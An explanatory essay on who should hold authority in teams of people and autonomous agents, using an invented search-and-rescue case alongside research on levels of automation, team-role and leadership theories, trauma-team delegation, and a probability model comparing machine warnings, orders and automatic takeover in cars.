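# Who holds authority in teams of people and autonomous agents, and when an AI may command a person

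## What authority means in a team of people and machines

A human-autonomy team is a team in which at least one person and at least one agent hold distinct roles, depend on each other's work and share a goal. An agent is a software system or robot that chooses its own actions toward a goal. Researchers have studied such teams in flight simulators, search-and-rescue exercises and video games, and companies have begun to place agents in office teams. Every team needs someone to set the goal, assign the work and settle disagreements. Authority is the recognised right to decide a given matter or to direct others on it. People usually keep that right, but some machines already give people binding instructions.

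In an invented case, Mara and Jonas are looking for a missing walker on a wooded hillside, an hour before dark. Mara leads the search from the road, and Jonas is riding a quad bike up a forest track. The third member of the team is an agent that plans their routes, tracks their positions, monitors the weather and river gauges, and sends directions to their handsets. When Jonas is two minutes from a ford, the agent sends him a message telling him to turn back now. A gauge upstream shows a sudden rise. But Jonas can see the ford, and the water looks low to him. He also thinks he sees something red on the far bank.

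Whether Jonas has to turn round depends on several things that everyday talk about who is "in charge" runs together.

### Authority, control, responsibility and ability

If Mara announced at the start that the agent's recalls are binding, the agent has authority over Jonas's route. If she said nothing, its authority is at best unclear. Control means actually steering what happens, with or without the right to do so. Jonas has control because his hands are on the handlebars. Responsibility means being answerable for the outcome, for example at an inquiry if somebody drowns. Ability is the means and skill to do the task well, including the information, time and equipment. The agent and Jonas each have part of it, because the agent has the gauge and Jonas can see the ford.

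The four ought to fit together in a particular way. Nobody should answer for more than they had the authority to decide, and nobody should have authority over more than they are able to handle. In short form, for each member and each matter:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Fairness requires the first half, and prudence requires the second. Ability makes control possible and authority makes it legitimate, but someone still has to exercise it.

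Suppose the agent's makers built it so that nobody, including Mara, can cancel a recall. Jonas turns back, the walker dies on the far bank, and the inquiry summons Mara because she led the search. She now has to answer for a decision she could not change. In the extreme version, a person takes all the blame for work the machine did entirely by itself. Teams can easily drift into this arrangement because the agent cannot take its share of the blame. It has no job, money or reputation to lose, so the people who built, bought or supervise it have to answer for what it decides.

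Authority can also exceed ability, sometimes by design. HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars, let its automation take over in an emergency when the driver had no time to react. Drivers kept the right to take back control, even though they were least able to use it well at that moment. The engineers knowingly accepted this mismatch because the law at the time required that drivers could always override the automation.

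Sometimes nobody has control because each party believes that another has it. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent in the group chats of more than 20 teams at a large technology company. The agent would react to a request for help, and colleagues who saw the reaction stayed quiet, although nobody was handling the request. The person who needed the help explained that "they assume someone is handling it".

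### Advise, command, block, act

The agent on the hillside could affect Jonas's decision in four ways.

The AI could advise Jonas that the ford may be rising and suggest he consider another route. He may decline the advice without having to explain why. It could command him, which means giving an instruction that the team expects him to follow. He is still driving, so he can disobey, but he would be breaking a rule and would have to account for it. It could block him, for example by cutting the throttle at the water's edge, which would leave him other options such as waiting or wading across. Or it could act in his place by turning the bike round and driving it down the track with him on it.

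A command depends entirely on authority, because without a recognised right to give it, "turn back now" is only advice. Blocking and acting depend on control, and they work whether or not anyone has granted the right. If the agent is wrong about the ford, Jonas can still save the situation by disobeying a command, but he can't get past a block unless the designers also built in an override, meaning a power to cancel or reverse another member's decision. A command is useless, however, when the person has no time to carry it out. For this reason, the US Air Force has fitted fighter aircraft with a system that takes over the flight controls when a crash into terrain is imminent. According to the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the system is credited with saving several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent.

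Whether an instruction is advice or a command depends on the authority of whoever gives it, not on its wording. Psychologists who classify teamwork make the same distinction. In their terms, a manager directs others from a position of authority, while an adviser has no authority over the person advised. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, applied that distinction to 54 experiments on human-AI teams. People managed others in 20 of the experiments and advised in 4. The AI advised in 32 and managed in 2. Most of the research under this label therefore concerns AI that a person is free to ignore. The search covered only papers that used the phrase "human-AI team" and appeared before April 2025, so the count excludes work that describes AI managers in other terms.

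The agent's right to command Jonas would most plausibly come from Mara, by delegation. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes how an operator can delegate to uncrewed military vehicles. The supervisor keeps overall responsibility and the authority that goes with it, and each act of delegation opens a "window of control authority" within which the subordinate may make its own choices. A supervisor can delegate by stating a goal, providing a plan, naming things to avoid, naming things the plan must include, or giving a policy that ranks outcomes. Mara might tell the agent to cover the north bank, to keep everyone out of fast water, and to value the searchers' safety above ground covered.

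In all five of Miller's methods, a person delegates to a machine. In the recall, the machine also gives an order to a second person, Jonas. If Mara delegated the power to recall, Jonas is obeying her indirectly, and by Miller's principle she should be able to cancel the order.

### Levels of automation

Engineers have an older term for how people and machines divide work, the level of automation, which is how much of a task the machine decides and does without a person. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the scale answered the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

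The scale has ten levels. Near the bottom, the computer lists the options, and one level higher it suggests one, which the person need not follow. At level five, the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, it acts unless the person stops it in time. At level seven, it does the job and reports afterwards. At level ten, it decides whether to do the job at all and whether to tell anyone. An agent that draws three routes for Mara to choose from is near the bottom. One that sends its own route to the handsets unless she cancels it within a minute is at level six.

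Critics object that such scales treat people and machines as interchangeable. They make the same objection to an ancestor of the scale, the Fitts list of 1951, which set out what humans and machines each do better so that designers could divide the work between them. Dekker and Woods, whose argument appears in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), complained that these schemes reduce automation to a "substitution problem", in which the designer swaps a machine into selected steps of a fixed sequence of work and expects less labour and fewer errors. This overlooks how the swap changes the rest of the work, a mistake now called the substitution myth, which *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) traces through the history of automation. When the agent takes over route planning, for example, Mara has to watch the agent. She also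 loses the familiarity with the terrain that planning used to give her, which she will want when the agent fails.

David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who had worked on levels of automation since the 1990s, replied in 2018, and the National Academies summarise their case in four points. The levels give the vague word "semi-autonomous" a meaning by showing the ways to share control of a function. They let researchers test systematically how automation affects people's workload, performance and grasp of the situation. The level for a task can change while the work goes on. Designers have to make these choices in any case.

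This is a good reply to the narrow charge of interchangeability, because a researcher who measures how automation changes the person beside it does not assume that it changes nothing. A main finding of this research is that more automation helps when all goes well but tends to leave people worse off when it fails, which is close to what the critics were saying.

The reply is less convincing on whether the levels are useful. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning found that only four of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis behind that finding had used anyone other than students. Across those four and their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, most of the correlations between the level of automation and how people fared were zero. They also report that several airlines wrote rigid levels into their policies and later dropped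 them, because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a ranked scale. Kaber's remaining defence is that the levels are convenient and nobody has a replacement. That is a fair reason to keep them as a vocabulary, but it gives little support for trusting their predictions about a cockpit or a control room.

The scale also doesn't address who may direct whom, because it ranks how much a machine decides and does about a task. At the low steps the person is free to ignore the computer's suggestions, and at the high steps the computer carries out its own choice. No step describes a computer making a choice that a person must carry out, which is what a binding recall would be. The National Academies define the level of automation partly as the authority an AI system has for a given task, which is different from authority over a colleague.

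The US Federal Aviation Administration's plans for urban air travel include a category called "human-over-the-loop", in which the person monitors passively and the automation tells that person whether to act and how. Kaliardos (2022), writing from inside the agency, asks in *Enough Fluff* whether people may step in when they want to or must wait until the automation dictates how. The definition leaves this open, so two aircraft could both belong to the category while their pilots had quite different rights to intervene.

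### Tool or teammate

The route planner is a member of the team and not just part of Jonas's equipment. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, explain the difference with the example of a fighter pilot. The pilot sets a heading on the autopilot as casually as a passenger picks a floor in a lift. But the same pilot would probably recoil at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot's life depends on both machines, but the autopilot does a narrow job that the pilot can easily check, while the drone makes its own decisions as conditions change, and the pilot has to rely on it to help when needed.

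This is an illustration, not an experiment. Lyons and colleagues concede that the line between automation and autonomy lies "in the eye of the human beholder". They also list three roles that a machine can fill in a team, none of which puts it in charge: supporting individual members, serving as an equal member, and supporting the team as a whole.

The definition at the head of this section requires distinct roles, mutual dependence and a common goal. It does not require trust or fellow feeling, so an agent can meet it without being a wingman. The hillside agent meets it, because Mara and Jonas rely on its routes and it relies on what they find. Many systems that researchers call teammates do not clearly meet it. In the largest group that Hughes and Habli identified, 18 of the 54 experiments, the AI makes a recommendation and a person who could have done the whole task alone decides. They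 find it hard to explain how such an AI is more than a tool. If a team had to include an AI that has unique capabilities and acts as a teammate, 25 of the experiments, or 46 percent, would not qualify.

Some researchers would rather not describe people and machines as a team. Kaliardos, a regulator, objects that specialists approving an aircraft design have to check each function against a clear description, and "mutual trust" or "shared understanding" gives them nothing to check. Kaliardos's agency already refuses to accept "situation awareness" as the sole description of what a cockpit display is for. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that calling machines teammates makes it less clear who is responsible for the result, as *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) recounts. Shneiderman wants designers to build "supertools" that leave people visibly in control. *Unraveling Human-AI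 Teaming* (2025) takes the opposite view and criticizes information systems research for still treating AI as a tool when agents have become close to full teammates.

Qadri and colleagues think that "tool" and "teammate" are both misleading words for an autonomous agent. The working agent they studied filed bug reports, scheduled meetings and messaged people unprompted, so calling it a tool hides how much initiative and judgement it had taken on. But "teammate" suggests someone who can feel shame or lose standing, and the usual ways of holding colleagues to account depend on that.

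The 17 users Qadri and colleagues interviewed disagreed about the agent's rank. One had noticed that some people dislike taking instructions from an agent, but welcomed a private message from the agent about work that had drifted from the team's plan. Another wanted it to challenge people the way a good project manager would. Interviews with 17 people at one company cannot establish how common each view is, but they do show that the teams had started using the agent before anyone had settled its place. Qadri and colleagues recommend that organisations state explicitly where the agent stands in the hierarchy and which person is accountable for what it does.

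## What theories of human teams say about who should lead

Meredith Belbin, a British management researcher, thought leading comes naturally to people with certain personalities. The American psychologist Richard Hackman treated leadership as a set of decisions that managers and teams can divide between them. Chester Barnard, a telephone company executive, held that leaders have only as much authority as their followers accept. All three were writing about people, so each idea needs checking before anyone applies it to an agent.

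### Belbin's team roles

Belbin and his colleagues spent nine years on their research, mostly at a staff college in Henley, England, where managers played business games. The researchers varied the mix of personalities and abilities in each team to see which teams did well. Belbin concluded that every member has a team role that suits their personality, in addition to a profession and a rank. His 1981 book described eight roles in four pairs.

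| Role | What the member does | Belbin's pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Co-ordinator | Organises and controls the team's activities | Team leaders |
| Shaper | Challenges accepted views and drives the team to win | Team leaders |
| Implementer | Turns top-level plans into action | Managers |
| Completer Finisher | Watches standards, errors and deadlines | Managers |
| Plant | Puts forward new ideas | Intellectuals |
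| Monitor Evaluator | Weighs the team's ideas against the goal | Intellectuals |
| Resource Investigator | Looks outside the team for ideas and resources | Negotiators |
| Team Worker | Holds the team together and supports its members | Negotiators |

Belbin later added a ninth role, the Specialist. In his theory, each person has two or three roles that come naturally, and the ideal team covers all nine evenly (Van Dierendonck and Groen, 2008, *Belbin Revisited*).

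Richards (2017), in *Escape from the factory of the robot monsters*, tried to apply the roles to teams of people and robots. Richards gives leadership to the Implementer, who sets the goal, and the Co-ordinator, who assigns the tasks. People and robots could share elements of every role. On the hillside, for example, the agent does some of the Co-ordinator's work when it plans routes for Mara and Jonas.

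Richards's scheme differs slightly from Belbin's, in which the Co-ordinator and the Shaper were team leaders and the Implementer was a manager. Later studies failed to confirm Belbin's pairings, so Richards is free to depart from them. The larger problem is that Richards's own table describes the Implementer as someone who "translates and applies" plans, which implies that somebody else made them. Giving a machine the power to choose a goal is very different from giving it the power to carry one out. An agent that turns Mara's plan into routes fits the table's description of an Implementer, but in Richards's text the Implementer would decide what the search is for.

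Researchers have also doubted whether Belbin's questionnaire, which asks people to divide ten points among possible reactions to each of several situations at work, measures the roles properly. Fisher, Macrosson and Sharp (1996), in *Further evidence concerning the Belbin Team Role Self-perception Inventory*, gave it to the same people twice and found the agreement between their scores unsatisfactory. Senior and Swailes, in *A Comparison of the Belbin Self Perception Inventory and Observer's Assessment Sheet*, collected colleagues' ratings of 65 members of management teams, but the colleagues agreed among themselves about only 35 of them. In another study that van Dierendonck and Groen review, the average correlation between 152 managers' scores for themselves and their observers' scores for the same role was only 0.27, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

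Belbin came to regard the early questionnaire as obsolete and warned against using it without observers. A revised Dutch version did better when Van Dierendonck and Groen tested it on 1,434 people and 6,702 observers. Its separate parts gave largely consistent results for each role and distinguished the roles from one another. But colleagues found it hard to recognise the Co-ordinator, one of the two roles to which Richards gives leadership. The expected correlation between two observers of the same person was only 0.24 for that role, compared with 0.54 for the Resource Investigator.

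Much of this criticism matters less for an agent, because its makers and users decide what work it does and nobody needs a questionnaire to discover its natural role. Belbin's list can therefore still serve as a checklist of jobs that someone must do in a team of people and agents. His prediction that balanced teams perform better is harder to apply to such teams, since the support for it is thin even among people. *Testing Belbin's team role theory of effective groups* found that six teams with a mix of roles did better than six made up entirely of Shapers, but that may only show that four people who all want to drive the team get in each other's way. Richards reports no test of the prediction with agents.

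### Hackman's division of authority

Hackman distinguished more carefully between choosing a goal and pursuing it. He divided authority over a team's work into four layers and named types of team by how many layers the team itself holds. Mountain Goat Software's *Two Types of Authority Leaders Must Give to Self-Organizing Teams* summarises this scheme for managers. Each type in the table keeps the authority of the types above it.

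| Type of team | Authority it adds | On the hillside |
|---|---|---|
| Manager-led | Doing the work | Riding up the track and checking the far bank |
| Self-managing | Managing the process | Choosing routes and calling searchers back |
| Self-designing | Designing the team | Bringing in a second rider |
| Self-governing | Setting direction | Deciding whether to search tonight at all |

Self-governing teams are the least common type in large organisations. Hackman's examples of them are a string quartet, a small group practice of physicians and a family grocery shop.

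Hackman (1998), in *Why Teams Don't Work*, recommends that managers be "unapologetic and insistent" about setting direction and let the team decide how to pursue it. In his experience, sharing authority makes managers and teams anxious, so they tend to give all of it to one side. A team with all the authority may fall into anarchy or head in the wrong direction, while a manager with all of it dictates procedures in detail and loses much of the benefit of having a team.

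The advice rests on observation. Hackman and his colleagues studied 33 groups, including airline crews, prison guards and economic analysts, and judged that probably four were effective, which is a small number from which to learn what makes a team succeed. Hackman acknowledged that experiments would be better, but few managers with work to finish would let a researcher assign their staff to teams at random.

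If Hackman is right, Mara should decide what the search is for and who takes part, and the agent could manage the process. A recall would then fall within the agent's authority. But Hackman wanted the team as a whole to manage its process. If the agent does this alone, Jonas is in a manager-led team with the agent as manager. Since the agent can send him a new instruction every few seconds, it could easily become the kind of manager Hackman warned about.

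The recall also shows that direction and means overlap. When the agent calls Jonas back from the ford, it ends the search of the far bank for the evening. If the walker is there, a decision about routes has settled the outcome of the search. Mara can keep that choice by stating beforehand, as part of the direction she sets, how much danger to the searchers she will accept.

Hackman later put the point about direction more strongly, writing in *Leading Teams* that "effective team self-management is impossible unless someone in authority sets the direction" (quoted by LeadershipNow). He was thinking of a human manager, but his argument only requires that the team has a clear direction and accepts the authority of whoever set it, so in principle an agent could set it too.

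### When the agent is the supervisor

Richards considers that possibility among several ways of arranging a mixed team. Usually a human supervisor sets the top-level goal, distributes the work to people and agents, and monitors them. An agent could also be the supervisor's partner and help work out the plan, which the person then passes on. Or an agent could be the supervisor, perhaps generating goals and setting them for the team. Finally, supervision could move as the work proceeds, with a person setting the goal and the team then picking a sub-supervisor to monitor progress.

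Richards expects people to accept an agent more readily as the supervisor's partner than as the supervisor, because they would still be dealing with a person, however the plan came about. *AI is Here to Stay* (Kugler and Aichroth, 2026) cites a finding that fits this guess, that people prefer feedback from AI only when they believe a human wrote it. A drawback of the partnership is that if Mara reads out every route the agent proposes without checking it, the agent is in control even though she holds the authority, and Jonas cannot tell.

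Richards also uses five roles from Scholtz's 2003 paper on human-robot interaction: supervisor, operator, teammate, mechanic or programmer, and bystander. On the hillside, Mara is the supervisor and Jonas a teammate. Someone steering a search drone by hand would be an operator, and a dog walker on the track would be a bystander. The list is useful because it includes people an organisation chart would leave out. The programmer never gives Jonas an order, but she chooses the water level that triggers a recall, and so decides in advance when he must turn round.

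Richards thinks that an agent supervisor would have trouble with the people under it, and that only other agents "would not question or interrogate tasks", unless they were designed to question them. This exception leaves little of the claim about agents, since their designers decide whether they question orders. Designers have a good reason to make them do so, because otherwise only the people in the team could catch a supervisor's mistake.

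Richards offers no evidence for the claim about people, which is probably too sweeping. Employees don't question every instruction from a human manager. If the agent told Jonas to take the left fork and both forks looked much the same, he would probably just take it.

### Authority as acceptance

In *The Functions of the Executive* (1938), Chester Barnard argued that an order carries authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. *Chester Barnard's moral persuasion, authenticity, and trust* calls this his "acceptance view of authority". He thought people accept an order when they understand it, believe it is compatible with the organisation's purpose and with their own interests as a whole, and are able to carry it out. Many orders meet these conditions so easily that they fall within a person's "zone of indifference", the range of orders he or she will follow without consciously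 questioning the authority behind them. The zone is wider for people who get a lot out of belonging to the organisation relative to the burdens it places on them.

The order to take the left fork falls within Jonas's zone, but the recall at the ford does not. He understands the message, can turn round, and does not want to drown. But he has seen something red on the far bank, so turning back seems to defeat the purpose of the search. On Barnard's account, the agent would do better to send him the gauge reading than to repeat the order more firmly. The reading would show him that turning back serves the search, because he cannot find anyone if he drowns.

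Acceptance can explain why people obey, but it is a poor test of whether they should. Someone who follows orders for fear of losing their job has also accepted them in Barnard's sense, because keeping the job is in their interest. *Incorporating the contrary*, a critique of Barnard's sociology, argues that he framed his concepts to legitimise the dominance of formal organisations. A company that made workers obey an agent could use Barnard's account in the same way, citing their compliance as proof that the agent's authority was legitimate.

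Followership theory, which studies leadership from the follower's side, distinguishes holding an official position from being accepted as a leader. Kugler and Aichroth describe two views within it. In the hierarchical view, leaders lead because of their position. In the "co-creation" view, people grant each other the roles of leader and follower as they interact. Kugler and Aichroth apply both views to four imagined workplaces, in which AI is a tool, a delegated agent, a team member or an autonomous partner.

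In Kugler and Aichroth's scenarios, an AI that is a team member ranks below the people, but they may let it lead for a while, for example when the work depends on spotting a pattern in data. An AI can also hold a leader's position, but only if it is an autonomous partner, and people remain legally and ethically responsible even then. Kugler and Aichroth built the scenarios from existing literature and did not observe any teams, so they can't say how often people would let an AI lead.

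Still, the distinction helps explain the hillside example. Mara can give the agent a position, but she cannot make Jonas accept it. Jonas may also get used to following an agent that Mara meant only to advise him, and the agent would then be leading him without anyone having decided that it should.

### Passing the lead back and forth

Richards's moving supervision has a close human parallel in emergency medicine. In *Dynamic Delegation*, Klein, Ziegert and colleagues (2006) studied the teams that treat newly arrived patients at a busy American trauma centre. They interviewed 33 staff and spent about 250 hours watching the treatment of some 175 patients. Each team lasted only 15 to 60 minutes, and several members might never have worked together before.

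Three people in each team could lead. In descending order of seniority, they were the attending surgeon, the fellow (a qualified doctor in an extra year of training) and the admitting resident (who was still learning a specialty). The staff expected only one of them to direct the treatment at a time. A doctor could take over from a more junior one at any time, but never from a more senior one.

In one case, the lead passed from the fellow to the attending surgeon and back within minutes. The fellow was running the team while the surgeon sat about eight feet from the bed. When the patient moaned, the surgeon walked over, questioned the fellow, ordered tests and went back to his chair.

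Seniors were more likely to step in when a case was urgent or unfamiliar. They held back when they trusted the junior or trusted themselves to repair the junior's mistakes. One fellow described the aim as giving residents "enough rope to hang themselves but not enough to hang the patient". Some surgeons were also more controlling by temperament than others.

Klein and colleagues saw few quarrels over these changes. They credit shared treatment protocols, the surgical tradition of rank, short rotations and experienced nurses. The nurses ranked below the residents, but when residents were making mistakes, the nurses told them to stop or fetched the attending.

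Klein and colleagues believe that this system makes the teams reliable while training their novices. Their study was not designed to prove this, since they looked for what the teams had in common and did not compare teams that passed the lead around more with teams that did so less. The study does show that a strict hierarchy can be flexible from minute to minute, as long as everyone knows who may take the lead back.

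Mara could use the same arrangement with the agent, letting it run the routes and taking over when something unfamiliar happens. In the trauma unit, urgent cases also went up to the attending surgeon, who was the most skilled person there and usually close by, but that may work less well at the ford. The agent gets the gauge reading first and Mara is down on the road, so handing the decision up to her could waste the two minutes Jonas has left.

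The surgeons' habit of delegating work when they could still repair any mistakes is a better guide. It gives Mara much stronger grounds for delegating the recall than the crossing. The team may be able to make up the time lost to a mistaken recall, but a mistaken order to cross could drown Jonas, and she could do nothing about it afterwards.

The nurses may be a better model for the agent than the surgeons. They watched the work closely, spoke up and went to a resident's superior when they had to, without outranking anyone. An agent in that position would warn Jonas and alert Mara at the same moment, and Mara would give the order to turn back, which works only if she can answer in time.

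### What an agent lacks as a leader

The trauma teams also relied on their members' career ambitions, which an agent does not have. One attending surgeon said that the reward for being a good fellow was to have the attending back off. Juniors put up with interruptions partly because they expected to hold the senior posts one day. Mara can restrict what the agent decides or switch it off, which protects the team from a repeat of the same mistake. But Jonas can't count on the threat of these measures to make the agent careful, as he might with a colleague whose job was at stake.

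The agent also doesn't share the danger to Jonas, who may drown if he rides into deep water. But Mara is safe on a road, and people in command often send others into dangers they don't face themselves, so the agent's safety matters less than it may seem to. Mara does know, when she gives the order, that she will have to face the inquiry, Jonas's family and the other searchers.

Leaders of self-managing teams already answer for decisions they did not make. "If they make the wrong decision, it still comes back on me", one says in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Lead a Self-Managing Team*. An attending surgeon in the trauma unit described signing for, and taking responsibility for, the actions of nurses who worked almost independently under what the surgeon called a "blank check order form". Mara could sign for the agent in the same way, but the agent has no job or licence to lose, whereas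 a reckless nurse could lose both even if the surgeon had signed.

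## A probability model of when a machine should take over or give orders

Whether the agent should order Jonas back from the ford or cut his engine itself depends on how often the agent is wrong, how often Jonas obeys it, and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, worked out part of this problem for cars. Inagaki is a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, and Sheridan co-wrote the report that introduced the ten levels of automation. They questioned the principle of "human-centered automation" that the human must have final authority over the machine. They thought that who should have authority depends on the situation, because authority is of little use to a driver who has almost no time to react. In their view, a machine should sometimes initiate a "trading of authority", in which authority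 over a task passes between person and machine while the work goes on.

### When the driver fails to brake

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard and the driver behind does nothing, perhaps because they are distracted. A computer in the second car checks whether the traffic situation is unsafe and, if so, whether the driver is already braking. If the driver isn't braking in an unsafe situation, the computer either sounds a warning or applies the emergency brakes itself.

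Both checks can go wrong. Let U mean that the situation is unsafe, and "U", in quotation marks, that the computer judges it to be unsafe. P("U"|U) is then the probability that the computer recognises an unsafe situation as unsafe. Similarly, P("NA"|NA) is the probability that, when the driver is taking no action, the computer detects it.

Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the two checks fail independently, so the probability that both are right is the product of the two. Automatic braking then prevents the accident with probability

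P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

A warning works only if the driver also responds to it, which adds a third factor:

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(driver acts|warning)

No probability can be greater than 1, so a warning can at best match automatic braking. An order fits the same formula, with the probability that the driver obeys as the last factor.

Some invented figures show how much more effective automatic braking can be than ordering the driver to brake. If the computer recognises 98 percent of dangers and 99 percent of failures to brake, automatic braking prevents 0.98 × 0.99, or 97.0 percent, of the accidents that would follow from those failures. If drivers obey 80 percent of correct orders, ordering them to brake prevents only 77.6 percent. The 80 percent is a guess, and only experiments could show how often people actually obey machines.

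The computer may also step in when nothing is wrong. If S stands for a safe situation in which the driver has no reason to brake, the probability of a false intervention is

P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA)

This is the same for a warning and automatic braking, but the consequences differ. A false warning is annoying and may teach the driver to distrust the system. A needless emergency stop may cause a rear-end collision.

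The computer can reduce false interventions by waiting for more information. But a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond, so a machine that takes over can wait longer than one that gives orders. On the hillside, the agent has to send the recall while Jonas still has time to read it and stop. It could wait to cut the engine until he reaches the water, and by then the gauge reading might have fallen again.

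Inagaki and Sheridan also assume that the two checks are independent, which lets them multiply the probabilities. But a single fault, such as a loss of power to the sensors, could spoil both checks at once.

### What each mistake costs

Inagaki and Sheridan did not assign numbers to how bad each outcome is, so nobody can tell from their model whether the extra accidents prevented are worth the extra false braking. The following example adds these numbers, again with invented figures.

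This example covers a million episodes in which the driver is not braking. One in every 1,000 is unsafe and will end in an accident unless someone brakes. The computer misreads 1 percent of the safe episodes as unsafe. Its other error rates are the same as before, and drivers still obey 80 percent of correct orders.

| What the computer does | Accidents prevented, out of 1,000 | Needless braking |
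|---|---|---|
| Brakes by itself | 970 | 9,890 |
| Orders the driver to brake, and drivers follow 20% of wrong orders | 776 | 1,978 |
| Orders the driver to brake, and drivers follow 80% of wrong orders | 776 | 7,912 |

If drivers follow only 20 percent of wrong orders, automatic braking prevents 194 more accidents than ordering the driver to brake, but it causes 7,912 more needless stops. It is therefore the better choice if an accident is more than about 41 times as bad as a needless stop. If drivers follow 80 percent of wrong orders, automatic braking causes only 1,978 more needless stops, and the threshold falls to about 10 times.

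The general rule is that acting beats ordering when

cost of accident / cost of wrong intervention > (safe episodes / unsafe episodes) × P("U"|S) / P("U"|U) × (1 − r) / (1 − q)

where q is the share of right orders that people follow and r is the share of wrong ones. The rule counts an order that the driver ignores as free, and it treats needless braking as equally costly whoever does it.

When q and r are equal, the last fraction is 1 and the threshold is about 10, which is also the point at which automatic braking becomes better than having no system. Below it, it is best to leave the driver alone, and above it, to brake automatically. Ordering is never best, because a driver who follows right and wrong orders equally often only makes the machine less reliable. Ordering can be best only if the driver can tell right orders from wrong ones. If drivers follow 80 percent of right orders and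 20 percent of wrong ones, for example, ordering is best whenever an accident is between about 2.5 and 41 times as bad as a needless stop.

This makes it risky to give a machine more authority simply to increase compliance. If Mara declares the recalls binding, Jonas will probably follow more of both the right and the wrong ones. If he follows them all, the effect is the same as letting the agent control the throttle directly, except that the response is slower.

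The example also shows how hard it would be to keep drivers' trust. The computer misreads only 1 percent of safe episodes, but safe episodes are so common that about ten of every eleven interventions are wrong. Drivers would soon learn to ignore the orders, including some of the correct ones, and q would fall below 80 percent.

Real detectors may also do worse than the one in the example. In *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support*, Itoh tried to detect when drivers in a simulator were distracted by mental arithmetic. An algorithm that used their eye movements caught between 59 and 88 percent of the distracted periods, depending on the driver, and raised false alarms in 5 to 17 percent of the other periods. Distraction is much harder to detect than a foot on the brake, and the figures come from only four drivers. But if a hazard detector caught 75 percent of dangers and misread 10 percent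 of safe episodes as dangerous, an accident would have to be about 530 times as bad as a needless stop before automatic braking was better than ordering the driver to brake, even with drivers who followed only 20 percent of wrong orders.

A machine may be able to give an order first and act only if the person doesn't respond in time. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, describes a pre-crash system that first tightens the seat belt and warns the driver, then brakes if the driver is too late. This gives the driver a chance to respond without making safety depend on the response. However, if the machine always acts when the driver ignores the warning, the driver can no longer prevent a wrong intervention by ignoring it. The driver would instead need a way to cancel the braking and enough time to do so.

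Inagaki also describes a risk that the formulas leave out. Japanese regulators worried that drivers would stop watching the road if cars performed every safety action automatically, so manufacturers designed the systems to reduce the damage from a collision rather than prevent it. Inagaki doubted that people would rely on emergency braking in this way, because it works for only a few seconds and a driver has little to gain by doing something else in that time. This argument is plausible for a single emergency, but it doesn't rule out a gradual loss of attention over months of driving.

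### When the machine forbids something

Inagaki and Sheridan's second case is a driver who is about to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. Here the computer must first check the driver for signs of a coming lane change, such as frequent glances at the side mirror, and then judge whether the change would be safe.

Besides sounding a warning, it can block the driver in two ways. A soft block makes the steering wheel stiffer, but the driver can still turn it by pushing harder. A hard block cancels the driver's steering altogether. If A stands for a driver who really is about to change lanes, a hard block prevents the accident with probability

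P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

For a soft block or a warning, this has to be multiplied by the probability that the driver gives up the manoeuvre.

A hard block therefore prevents the most accidents in theory, but it leaves the driver no way to correct the computer's mistakes. Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* ("Can machines prevent accidents caused by human error?"), accepts hard blocks if the machine's judgement is guaranteed to be correct. In the counterexample, a tanker full of petrol suddenly brakes just ahead, and even braking as hard as possible won't prevent a collision. The driver's best hope might be to swerve into the next lane, even at the risk of a lesser crash, but a hard block would prevent this.

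Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, compared warnings with automatic action in a driving simulator. Ten students drove at about 80 km/h on a simulated motorway while adding pairs of numbers aloud, a task meant to reduce their awareness of the traffic. In one scenario, a lane closure made them pull out while a faster car was in their blind spot. In another, a car cut in front of them and braked. Each student met each hazard twice with no help, twice with a warning and twice with automatic action, giving 20 encounters per hazard in each condition.

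| Collisions in 20 encounters | No help | Warning | Computer acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes (hard block on steering) | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Car cutting in (automatic braking) | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Both kinds of help clearly reduced collisions in the lane-change scenario, though practice may explain some of the improvement because every student drove without help first. The model ranks the block first, but it did no better than the warning in this scenario. However, the difference between one collision and three is too small to mean much.

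After the lane-change runs, the students rated the block and the warning as about equally effective but found the block less acceptable. After the braking runs, the researchers found no difference in how acceptable the students thought the warning and the automatic braking were.

Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture from later experiments in this series that people may accept a machine that takes over when it does something they cannot do or have failed to do, but may resist one that forbids something they want to do. This fits the students' ratings, but so do other explanations. For example, a steering wheel that stops responding may be more alarming than a car that slows down. The 2006 experiment also compared acceptance only within each scenario, so it did not directly test whether people resent being blocked more than being replaced.

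Surprise may be part of the explanation. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007), in *Support by Warning or by Action*, found that drivers accepted a system that acted on its own as long as it could not surprise them. Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation*, report that drivers did not always appreciate interventions that made them safer if they did not understand what the automation was trying to do. Inagaki and Itoh therefore use an extra level of automation, 6.5, at which the computer tells the person what it is going to do and then acts immediately, without allowing a veto.

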